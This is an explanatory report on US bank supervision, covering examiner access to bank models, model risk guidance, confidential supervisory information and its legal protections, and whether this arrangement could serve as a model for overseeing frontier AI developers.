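# Confidential Supervisory Information in Banking as a Model for Overseeing AI Developers

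## What bank supervision is and why AI policy looks to it

Bank supervision is ongoing oversight of a bank by officials who can see its internal information and have discretion over how to respond. In the United States, government officials called examiners go through a bank's books, systems and models and question its staff. American law treats most of what they learn as confidential supervisory information (CSI), meaning information that a bank agency creates or obtains through supervision and that neither the agency's staff nor the bank may freely disclose. This arrangement has few parallels elsewhere in American government. In 2025 and 2026, several proposals for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems borrowed from it.

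### Regulation, supervision and enforcement

In the strict sense, regulation means writing general rules for all banks of a certain kind, such as a minimum on the capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) that a bank must hold. People often use the word more loosely for anything the government does to a bank. Enforcement is the formal legal response to misconduct, such as a fine or an order to stop. Supervision goes on all the time, whether or not a bank has broken any rule.

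Suppose a bank holds all the capital the rules require, but an examiner reading its loan files notices that lending on office buildings has doubled within a year and that the property valuations behind the loans are old. Perhaps no rule forbids either. The examiner can still tell the managers to get new valuations and check some months later whether they did. All of this is supervision, and the agency moves to enforcement only when it fines the bank or issues a binding order.

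In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo argues that examiners need to do more than check compliance with the half a dozen volumes of American bank rules because nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failing, which is what the public wants to limit. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney, but there is no comparable measurement of a bank's chance of collapse, so the rules rely on proxies such as capital or liquidity (cash and assets that the bank can sell quickly). A bank can satisfy the rules on these proxies while its actual risk climbs. A balance sheet shows investors what percentage of a bank's assets are commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made those loans or what the buildings are worth now. Money can also move very quickly into new lines of business.

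Tarullo says examiners are there partly to find breaches of the rules and partly to catch activities that defeat the rules' purpose, by design or by accident. He complains that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Without that standard, he says, almost any bank failure can look afterwards like a failure of supervision.

How far supervision reaches beyond the rules is disputed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a guide to its own work, and the historian Sean Vanatta compared two editions of it at a book launch recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025). The 2021 edition presents supervision mostly as a check on compliance. In the 1954 edition, supervisors also made managers correct unsound practices and advised small banks. Vanatta suspects that the description has shrunk more than the activity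 has. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown and Vanatta reject the compliance account outright. They describe a process in which officials repeatedly make policy decisions, using discretion within rules that Congress deliberately left broad.

The biggest banks agree that supervision is more than compliance, and they dislike that. Their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, counts over 5,000 examiners and says that supervision has in practice become "operational control" of the banks. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, published in American Affairs, quotes that phrase and largely accepts it as a description.

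### Who examines banks, and what an examination produces

Several agencies share bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined its system, along with the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. State banking departments examine the banks they charter, which means many banks have both a state and a federal supervisor.

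The division of labour is untidy inside the agencies too. The Federal Reserve has long carried out supervision through its twelve regional Reserve Banks. In October 2026 its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced a move to five regions with one accountable leader each. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), she was responding to concerns about blurred responsibility and a proliferation of committees, raised in a review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse.

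A bank must undergo a "full-scope" examination every 12 to 18 months, though agencies usually spread the closest reviews of particular areas over a longer period, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Take Steps To Refocus Supervision*. The standard interval is 12 months. According to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), banks qualify for the 18-month interval if they have less than $6 billion in assets (the limit was $3 billion until September 2026), ample capital, good ratings and no formal order outstanding. The calendar matters much less for the largest banks, because each has a dedicated team of supervisors who watch it continuously and talk with its officers often, including about matters that no statute or regulation mentions.

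As part of an examination, examiners give the bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component and then assign a composite score. The system covers more than 8,500 institutions, including credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

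The composite rating is a judgement about the whole bank, and the current instructions tell examiners to give management "special consideration". A 2026 Federal Register notice from the agencies' joint council reports that management was the most influential component in ratings from 2000 to 2025, particularly in recent years. In May 2026 the council proposed dropping the special consideration and reserving a management score of 3 or worse mainly for weaknesses that create material financial risk. Banks had complained that examiners were marking them down over paperwork. The opposing worry is that bad management tends to appear before bad financial results, so waiting for those results before lowering a rating gives less warning.

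The more specific product is the matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written demand that a bank correct a weakness. Examiners had wide latitude over when to write one, but the OCC and the FDIC narrowed it in August 2026 with a joint rule that takes effect on 2 November (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). Under OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances already or, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, be one that "could reasonably be expected to" do so or to threaten the deposit insurance fund with material loss. An actual violation of banking law also qualifies.

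Weaknesses that fall short of this become "supervisory observations", which a bank can choose whether to act on and its managers need not show to the board. A more serious problem may count as an "unsafe or unsound practice", but only if it has caused harm or is likely to. Such a practice gives the agency grounds for an enforcement order, which is formal, legally binding and usually public.

American bank enforcement had relied on that phrase for decades without a definition in the statute, as National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* points out. The agencies have still declined to set numerical thresholds for "likely" or "material". Examiners must give objective facts and sound reasons, but two competent examiners could still judge the same loan book differently.

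### Why a bank obeys a request

Most of what supervisors tell a bank to do is not legally binding, but banks usually comply. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours tighter limits on examiners, describes matters requiring attention (MRAs) as informal communications that often work as de facto mandates, and few people on either side of the debate would dispute this.

The reason is what the same agency can do to the bank later. At the extreme, it can take away the bank's charter or deposit insurance, and losing either would generally put the bank out of business. It can also issue orders, impose fines and remove officers. Mergers and new branches need agency approval, and an agency can hold back a merger over doubts about a bank's "managerial resources". Merger deals are often urgent, and Tarullo observes that banks may attend to supervisors' complaints far more diligently around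 a merger application than at other times.

Ratings also put pressure on banks. A low CAMELS score raises a bank's deposit insurance premium and can require it to seek approval before changing its directors or senior managers. Since 1999, a banking group that wants to own an investment bank has needed "well managed" banks, which the law defines as those with a composite rating of 1 or 2 (or its equivalent). Until the council's proposal takes effect, the management score also depends partly on how responsive a bank is to supervisors' recommendations, so a bank that ignores a nominally voluntary request risks a worse rating for doing so.

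### From state examiners to the modern remedies

These powers developed piecemeal. State governments were examining banks in the early 1800s, and the National Banking Act of 1863 added federal supervision by creating the OCC. The OCC's sanction was to close a national bank that broke the statute, for example by failing to back its banknotes with government bonds. Closing a bank over a modest breach would deprive the local economy of credit, so the Comptroller often chose not to, and examiners used the threat of closure to press for other changes. They could demand that a bank stop imprudent but lawful conduct, but if it refused, they had no legal recourse unless it had also broken the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it. Tarullo, drawing on the book-length history by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, notes that the law both gave examiners their leverage and limited it.

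Bank supervision took roughly its present form in the 1930s. On taking office in March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to halt a run, then allowed banks to reopen in stages. Officials used examiners' files to decide which banks could open quickly, which had to close and which needed closer review. The sorting was imperfect, but the public trusted it, and Conti-Brown and Vanatta treat the episode as the point at which supervision matured. Congress then widened the supervisors' role and created federal deposit insurance, which made the government formally liable to insured depositors when a bank failed.

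Officials disagreed about what the enlarged power was for. Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve, wanted examiners to encourage lending when the economy needed it. Leo Crowley of the FDIC, which had an insurance fund to protect, wanted them to limit risk, and neither view ever fully prevailed.

Intermediate remedies came later. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and to remove officials who had broken the law or engaged in such practices. In 1978 it added fines and told the agencies to examine banks on uniform principles, which led to the first version of the CAMELS system in 1979. Capital rules became binding only in the 1980s. Before then, capital ratios were guidelines, and a bank that fell short drew an examiner's attention. For most of its history, American bank oversight relied mainly on supervisors' judgement, and its extensive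 rulebook is recent.

### The bargain, and the question for AI

Conti-Brown and Vanatta write that supervisors have used this discretion "mostly in secret" for over 160 years. The secrecy covers examination reports, ratings, MRAs and the letters between a bank and its supervisor. Even the OCC's internal manual on MRAs was not public until August 2026 (OCC 2026). The OCC and the FDIC are now revising their rules on who may disclose what, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), though neither agency proposes to open the files to the public.

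In this report, "the bargain" means that a bank gives examiners deep access and the findings are kept from the public. Nobody negotiated this arrangement, and a bank cannot refuse the access, because examiners' authority comes from statute. Still, examiners see what no investor or journalist could, and the bank can show its weaknesses to the government without showing them to its depositors. The public gets protection it must take largely on trust, since it usually learns of a problem only when an agency issues an enforcement order or the bank fails.

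Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's most sensitive asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Outsiders judging a developer face some of the same difficulties as investors judging a bank. They cannot see how the company tested a model or what it found, and there is no agreed way to measure how likely the model is to do serious harm.

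Officials already learn some of this privately, by invitation. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of five major banks to brief them on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* recounts the meeting. Two months later a presidential order set up federal cyber security reviews of frontier models, but they are only voluntary, according to the newsletter Open Banker.

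In May 2026 two Wharton School professors went further and argued that bank supervision "offers the best framework" for overseeing the most advanced AI laboratories. The quotation comes from A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post that objects to creating another body of experts. The post reports that the professors preferred the banking model to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration and to new product-safety laws. They are almost certainly Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), whose commentary appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* three days before the post. If so, one of them is the Conti-Brown who co-wrote the history of supervision.

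Some AI policy proposals borrow from other parts of finance. Thomas (2026), writing for Lawfare, calls for an industry body under federal supervision, modeled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, and Google and the head of its AI laboratory have backed versions of that idea. The Wharton proposal puts government examiners closest to the company. It also raises the questions of whether a public body could see everything inside an AI company while publishing little of what it saw, and whether that would be wise.

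## How examiners get to see a bank's models

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, to price assets that rarely trade and to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. Examiners can ask to see any of these models because Congress gave them power to examine everything in the bank. The agencies have also published guidance on model risk management, meaning a bank's procedures for checking that its models are sound and properly used. That guidance concerns the bank's own conduct, so examiners kept all their access when the agencies replaced the main version in April 2026.

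### Access comes from the examination statutes

For national banks, examiners' power comes from section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*. An examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, and must report in full to the Comptroller of the Currency. The provision derives from an 1864 act. It does not list which records count as "affairs", so examiners can inspect a pricing model just as they can a loan file.

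Section 481 also covers a bank's affiliates (broadly, the other companies in its corporate group), as far as examiners need to understand their dealings with the bank. A bank therefore cannot keep a model from examiners by moving it to a sister company. If an affiliate turns examiners away, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and in principle can forfeit its rights and franchises. Congress raised the maximum daily penalty from $100 in 1989. Section 1820 of the same title gives the FDIC's examiners a similar power over insured banks and sets the timetable for full-scope examinations.

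Banks also buy many of their models from companies outside the group, and the Bank Service Company Act lets examiners inspect some of this outside work. Under section 1867(c) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, when a bank has someone else perform certain services for it, its agency may regulate and examine the work "as if such services were being performed by the depository institution itself". The bank must notify the agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. Until 1978, a bank could outsource such a service only if both it and the vendor had assured the agency that examiners could inspect the work. Congress replaced the assurances with the notice requirement, and the agency's power now applies whether or not the vendor agrees to it.

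It is less clear how far this applies to models. The section covers services that the Act authorises, a category that developed around bookkeeping and data processing, and only the vendor's performance of those services for the bank. A vendor that runs a scoring model on its own computers and sends back the results seems to be performing a service, but one that licenses software for the bank to run may not be. On a literal reading, the section would also cover an AI company that processed transactions for a bank, but examiners could inspect only that work, not how the company trained its models or what it did for customers outside banking.

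Some of the most revealing documents about a model are legal advice, such as a memo on whether a lending model treats one racial group worse than another. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep such advice out of court, but the company can lose that protection by showing the advice to an outsider. Section 1828(x) removes that risk for banks. It says that giving information to a bank agency during supervision "shall not be construed as waiving, destroying, or otherwise affecting any privilege", as quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*. A bank can therefore show the memo to its examiner and still refuse it to a customer who sues. The article still advises that when a regulator interviews a bank's in-house lawyer, someone should put on record that the disclosure does not waive privilege.

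According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulators' Legal Authority to Compel the Production of Material* (2018), the federal bank agencies and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau claim that they can compel a bank to hand over privileged papers, and seven law firms argued that they cannot. The rule against waiver makes this dispute less pressing, since a bank that volunteers a memo keeps its protection against everyone except the agency, which has read the memo and can act on it.

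### What the 2011 guidance expected of banks

The statutes let examiners look at a model but set no standard for a good one. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) supplied a standard, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation letter that carried it. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, and it identified two sources of model risk. A model might contain an error in its theory, data or code, or a bank might misuse a sound model, for example by applying one built for one kind of borrower to a different kind.

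The main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the trading desk's profits has the wrong incentives, and a skilled one whom senior managers ignore has no influence. The agencies also warned banks not to rely on a model's users for this work, because users are less likely to question an output that favours them.

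Each bank was to keep a firm-wide inventory of the models it was using, developing or had recently retired, with each one's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. The documentation had to be good enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and where it was weak. The agencies listed supervisors among those who benefit from this. An examiner who knows nothing about a bank's models can use the inventory to pick the ones that matter most and ask for their files.

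Validation, a check of the model by people independent of its developers, was to have three elements. The first was conceptual soundness. Reviewers considered whether the theory, the choice of variables and the data made sense for the bank's purpose, and tested how much the output changed when they altered the inputs slightly. The second was ongoing monitoring. Staff checked that the data feeding the model was still accurate, compared its results with those of other models and tracked how often employees overrode it. Frequent overrides were often a sign that the model needed revision. The third, outcomes analysis, compared the model's predictions with what actually happened, including data from periods that the developers had not used to build it.

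Banks were to review every model at least once a year. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, they were to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

The agencies applied the same principles to models bought from vendors. Vendors often treat their code as a trade secret, so the agencies accepted that a bank might not get "full access to computer coding and implementation details". A bank without that access was to rely more on testing the model from outside, by changing its inputs and comparing its outputs with another model's. It was also to obtain evidence from the vendor of how the model was designed and tested, ask what data the vendor had used and whether that data was representative of the bank's own customers, and track the model's performance against the bank's own results. The bank needed a plan in case the vendor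 went out of business.

Banks often fell short of even this. *Validating Vendor Models*, by RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models for banks, lists the usual obstacles. Besides the missing code, validators often have inadequate documentation and no development data, and they cannot interview the developer or find anyone who can tell them what the custom settings do.

### What changed in April 2026

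On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps much of the substance, including effective challenge, the three elements of validation and the expectation that banks will validate vendors' products even when they do not have the code. But the agencies changed whom the guidance is for and what happens to a bank that ignores it.

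They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It generally doesn't apply to smaller banks unless they use many models or unusually complex ones, or do business beyond ordinary community banking. The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They no longer call for a yearly review, and they now describe keeping a model inventory as common industry practice rather than something a bank "should" do.

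The new text also says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies keep the right to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which fits better with the footnote.

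This changes what an examiner must show. Before, an examiner who found that a bank had never validated an important model could cite the guidance. Now the lapse has to meet the OCC and FDIC's August test of material harm, which is hard to show for a model that has not yet gone wrong. But there is also evidence that banks had been treating non-binding advice as law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

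On the same day, the OCC rescinded two sets of instructions for its examiners, the model risk booklet of its handbook and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

The agencies also left generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) out of the new guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to decide which controls suit these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the hardest questions. The agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of AI, "in the near future", but had apparently not done so by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI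 threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology.

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI agents. According to the version in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the agencies wanted to know what limits banks had set, whether banks could trace an agent's decisions afterwards and how they would shut an agent down. The agencies also asked about technology developed in China. Their own guidance excluded these systems, but they could still ask about them because their power to ask did not come from the guidance.

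Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to older models. OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term, and tells examiners to adjust their scrutiny to the consequences if a system failed. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal memos. The agency used AI to help prepare the document and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

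The framework creates no new duties for banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes how often it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. It does identify a weakness in the older approach. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary from run to run or its vendor keeps changing it. The rules on vendors are unsettled, and the agencies were still collecting comments on a new version in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

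### A bought-in credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets buys a statistical model to score applicants for car loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and missed payments to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within two years. The vendor built it from loan records pooled from many lenders, and will not release the code or the weight the model gives each input. This example is invented, but the steps follow the guidance.

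Before buying, the bank asks how the vendor developed and tested the model. It learns that most of the pooled loans went to salaried people in cities, while many of its own customers are farmers who get most of their income once a year. The bank cannot rebuild the model, but it can record the limitation, and for now it sends farmers' applications to a loan officer.

Next, the bank's validators test the model from outside. They take 10,000 old applications, raise each applicant's debts slightly and score the applications again. Most estimates move by a tenth of a percentage point, but a few jump from 2% to 9%. A jump like that suggests the model is unstable for those applicants, so the validators ask the vendor to explain it. They also score the same applications with a credit bureau's model and look closely at the cases where the two models disagree.

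Two years after launch, the bank can compare the model's predictions with results. Among 5,000 borrowers with an estimated 2% probability of default, the model predicted about 100 defaults, but there were 160. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 10, and the gap of 60 would be six standard deviations, far too large to be chance. But a recession or a bad harvest can make many borrowers default at once, so the gap may be due more to the economy than to the model. The validators therefore also check whether the model ranks borrowers correctly by risk. If borrowers scored at 4% still default about twice as often as those scored at 2%, it does, and the bank can raise the estimates without replacing the model.

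By this point the vendor, the bank and the examiner each hold different pieces of information.

| Information | Vendor | Bank | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Has them | Does not have them | Cannot get them from the bank; possibly from the vendor under section 1867(c) |
| Data used to build the model | Has it | Has the vendor's description | Can read that description |
| Bank's own tests | Sees them only if the bank shares them | Has them | Can read them |
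| Defaults among the bank's borrowers | Sees them only if the bank shares them | Has them | Can read them |
| Loan officers' overrides, committee minutes and internal disputes | Does not see them | Has them | Can read them and question the people involved |
| Results at other banks using the same model | Has whatever those banks share | Does not usually have them | Can read them at every bank the agency supervises |

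The examiner finds the model in the inventory and asks for the validation report and the monitoring results. The results show 160 defaults against an expected 100, so the examiner asks when staff noticed, whom they told and what the bank did next. If the validators raised the problem promptly and the bank adjusted the estimates, the examiner may take the matter no further. If nobody read the report for a year while the bank kept lending, the examiner has found a weakness in management, which is more serious than the faulty estimates.

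Even so, this may not be enough to justify a matter requiring attention. If each extra default costs the bank $10,000, all 60 cost $600,000, which is very little for a bank of this size. The examiner could probably make only a supervisory observation unless the same failure affected much larger portfolios.

Access to several banks can also reveal a problem that no single bank would spot. If four banks use the same model and each has 60% more defaults than predicted, each may blame its local economy. An examiner who had read all four files would suspect the model. The secrecy rules determine what the examiner could then tell any one of the banks.

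### Whether examiners read the code

The examiner in this example never reads the vendor's code, which the bank does not have. If a bank built the model itself, nothing in section 481 stops an examiner from demanding the code and every parameter, or from questioning the developers under oath. Usually, however, examiners seem to inspect how the bank checks the model rather than the model itself. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced the 2011 text, described it as an aid to banks and supervisors "as they assess organizations' management of model risk". The state playbook consists of questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, and the OCC's new framework is about how banks use and control their AI. None of this is an instruction to rebuild a bank's model or run it independently. Examination files are confidential, so outsiders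 cannot count how often examiners go further.

This approach makes sense because a large bank has far more models than an examination team could test, and it knows its own customers better than the team does. An examiner who personally validated a model would also find it awkward to criticise the bank later for relying on it. But the approach depends on the bank's own reviewers being competent and candid, since an examiner who reads only their validation report may repeat its mistakes. In early 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio, and the model understated the risk on positions that later lost billions.

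### Models that need permission

A bank can start using a credit-scoring model without approval, but it needs approval for some models that determine how much capital it must hold. The largest banks have been able to calculate part of their requirement with their own models, which gives them a strong incentive to underestimate risk, because a lower estimate means they can hold less capital. The Federal Reserve pointed out in 2011 that the capital rules explicitly require validation. These requirements are in regulations, which are binding, unlike guidance.

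Under the capital rule for trading risk that the agencies adopted in 2012, a bank had to get its agency's written approval before using an internal model for the calculation, and the agency could later withdraw that approval. The main measure was value-at-risk, here an estimate of the loss over ten trading days that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. The bank had to hold capital equal to its latest estimate or to its average estimate over the past 60 trading days times a multiplier of at least 3, whichever was higher, plus further charges.

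The multiplier depended on how well the model had been performing. The bank compared each day's trading result with a one-day version of the estimate, also at the 1% level. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a sound model's estimate on about 2.5 days. The multiplier stayed at 3 if there were four or fewer such days, and rose in steps from five days, reaching 4 at ten or more. For a bank with an average ten-day estimate of $100 million, an increase in the multiplier from 3 to 4 raised the charge from $300 million to $400 million.

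For these models, the bank had to persuade the agency to approve them before using them, and a run of bad forecasts raised its capital requirement without anyone having to write a critical letter. Much of the evidence still came from the bank, so the agency's approval was not an independent estimate of the risk. The method also requires frequent results to compare with the forecasts. A trading desk has a result every day, while the car-loan model in the example took two years to produce its first full set, and a model meant to predict rare disasters might never have enough results to test it.

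### The security cost of access

Giving examiners information also exposes it to anyone who breaks into the examiners' systems. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in its examinations. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had access to around 150,000 messages from about 100 officials' accounts, and had been reading them for more than a year. It also reported that JPMorgan and BNY then sent the OCC less information electronically.

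In July 2026, fifteen months after the OCC's disclosure, the bank agencies made commitments on how they handle highly sensitive information. Much of the danger comes from the copies that agencies keep. If an examiner has a model's weights sent by email, the bank no longer controls who can read that copy, and an intruder could later find it in the agency's files. Reading the weights on a screen at the bank leaves no copy with the agency.

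## Confidential supervisory information: what is secret, who owns it and who may see it

The copies an agency keeps, and whatever its examiners write after reading them, are confidential supervisory information (CSI). Unusually, the agency controls CSI even when the bank holds it. A bank needs the agency's permission, or an exception in the agency's rules, to tell an investor, a supplier or a journalist what its examiner said about it.

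### Three agencies, three definitions

Each federal bank agency has its own rule on confidential supervisory information (CSI) in Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Reserve's rule, in part 261, covers non-public information that it creates or obtains in its supervisory, investigative or enforcement work, such as examination reports and supervisory letters. According to the electronic edition of the Code (eCFR), CSI excludes documents that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and holds itself, provided they contain no CSI, and anything the law requires the agency to publish, such as final enforcement orders.

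The FDIC uses the term "confidential information" in part 309. *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a rule the FDIC proposed in June, would apply the term to any FDIC record that is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), including records of consumers' complaints, and to anything derived from such a record.

The OCC's rule, in part 4, has a still wider category, "non-public OCC information", and does not define CSI separately. A proposal published in August (OCC, 2026) would make CSI a subset of that category, consisting of records that the agency could withhold under the FOIA exemption for bank examinations or the bank examination privilege recognized by courts. Confidential information about the OCC's own finances would be non-public but not CSI.

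All three agencies would treat an examination report as confidential. A bank's own papers are harder to classify once an examiner has read them. In the OCC's example, the copy of a business plan on the bank's computer is not CSI, but the copy the bank sends to the OCC during an examination is. The Federal Reserve already takes this approach. Without it, a bank that showed examiners its business plan might need the government's permission to show the plan to anyone else.

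The rule also stops a bank from hiding its own records by giving them to the government. If a customer sues and asks for the bank's lending policy, the bank cannot refuse just because an examiner has a copy.

### What it means for the agency to own a finding

Under the OCC's current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, "All non-public OCC information remains the property of the OCC". The Federal Reserve claims ownership of its CSI in similar terms. A bank must act on its examination report and keeps a copy, but may show it only to people the rule allows. For a national bank, these are mainly its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors and, in some cases, consultants. A bank supervised by the FDIC has less freedom. The FDIC says its current rule requires prior approval for almost any disclosure outside the bank, except for some examination material that the bank can give its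 parent company.

A bank with the best CAMELS rating, 1, cannot advertise it, and a bank that thinks its examiner made a mistake cannot publish the report to dispute the finding. Under the OCC's proposal, someone who obtains CSI without authority may not copy it or pass it on, and the file remains confidential after the bank has closed.

The OCC does not sell examination reports, and its ownership of them serves mainly as a right to stop other people from circulating them. The August proposal makes this more explicit. Information would be the OCC's property while the OCC holds it, but in anyone else's hands it would be the OCC's property only to the extent that the rules restrict sharing it.

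### How CSI differs from other secrets

CSI overlaps with several better-known kinds of secret. The examples in the table below come from the imaginary bank that bought a credit-scoring model for car loans.

| Kind of information | Why the law protects it | Who may release it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | To prevent runs and keep banks and examiners candid | The agency | An examiner's opinion that managers reacted too slowly to defaults |
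| Trade secret | It is valuable because competitors do not have it | Its owner | The vendor's code |
| Attorney-client communication | People need frank legal advice | The client | A lawyer's memo on whether the model discriminates |
| Classified information | Disclosure could damage national security | The government | None at this bank |
| Ordinary business record | No special protection beyond the bank's wish for privacy | The bank, or a court can order it | The monthly default figures |

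One document can belong to more than one category. If the vendor gives the OCC its technical documentation, the documentation is still the vendor's trade secret, and the copy in the OCC's files is also CSI. Another FOIA exemption, Exemption 4, protects private commercial information whether or not it relates to an examination. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a company relying on this exemption need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies at least when the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

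CSI differs from classified information in that bank employees can read an examination report without a security clearance. The people who know the most about the problems in a report usually work for the criticised bank, and they need to read the report to fix them.

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. CSI has a similar limit, so a bank remains free to say that its customers defaulted, whether or not an examiner noticed.

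### Why the public cannot request it

Anyone can use FOIA to request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8 covers matter "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that an agency uses to supervise financial institutions. The Federal Reserve's rule in the eCFR repeats the quoted wording.

The phrase "related to" gives the exemption much of its reach. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the publisher of *Consumer Reports* wanted the OCC's findings on whether banks were obeying the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to tell borrowers the cost of credit. News that a bank had broken those rules would probably not make depositors panic, but the federal appeals court in Washington still ruled for the OCC. The court found the wording so broad that it refused to limit the exemption to documents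 whose release could cause the kind of harm Congress had in mind.

Courts have said the exemption has two purposes. The main one is to prevent bank runs, since depositors might withdraw their money if an examiner's doubts about a bank were published. The other is to encourage banks to cooperate with examiners. In 2014 a federal judge in Washington wrote that the exemption "casts a wide net of non-disclosure over any documents that are logically connected" to a report, and the OCC now relies on that reading.

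FOIA's exemptions let an agency withhold a record but do not themselves require it to. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. FOIA also applies only to agencies, so it does not stop a bank from publishing its own copy of an examination report. The agencies therefore also need their own regulations.

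### The criminal statutes

eCFR's *Organization and Functions, Availability and Release of Information, Contracting Outreach Program* lists three criminal statutes among the legal authorities for the OCC's rule. Two are aimed at officials. Section 1905 of Title 18, usually called the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets or other confidential business information they learned at work, unless the law authorises it. Section 1906 makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal the collateral or names of a bank's borrowers without permission. Each carries a maximum prison term of one year.

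The third, section 641, is a general statute against stealing government property and applies to anyone. An OCC table of criminal penalties lists a maximum of ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less. The OCC's claim to own its information matters here because the section covers only property that belongs to the government. Prosecutors used the section in 2015 against a New York Fed employee who had passed confidential papers to a contact at Goldman Sachs.

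It is now less clear that examiners' findings count as property for this purpose. In 2020, in a case about officials who closed lanes of a bridge to punish a mayor, the Supreme Court held that a regulator's decisions are not property under the fraud statutes. The Justice Department later told an appeals court that confidential government information must typically have economic value to the agency holding it to count as property under those statutes, and that a related analysis applies to section 641. An examination report is useful to the OCC for supervising a bank, not for any money the OCC could get by selling it.

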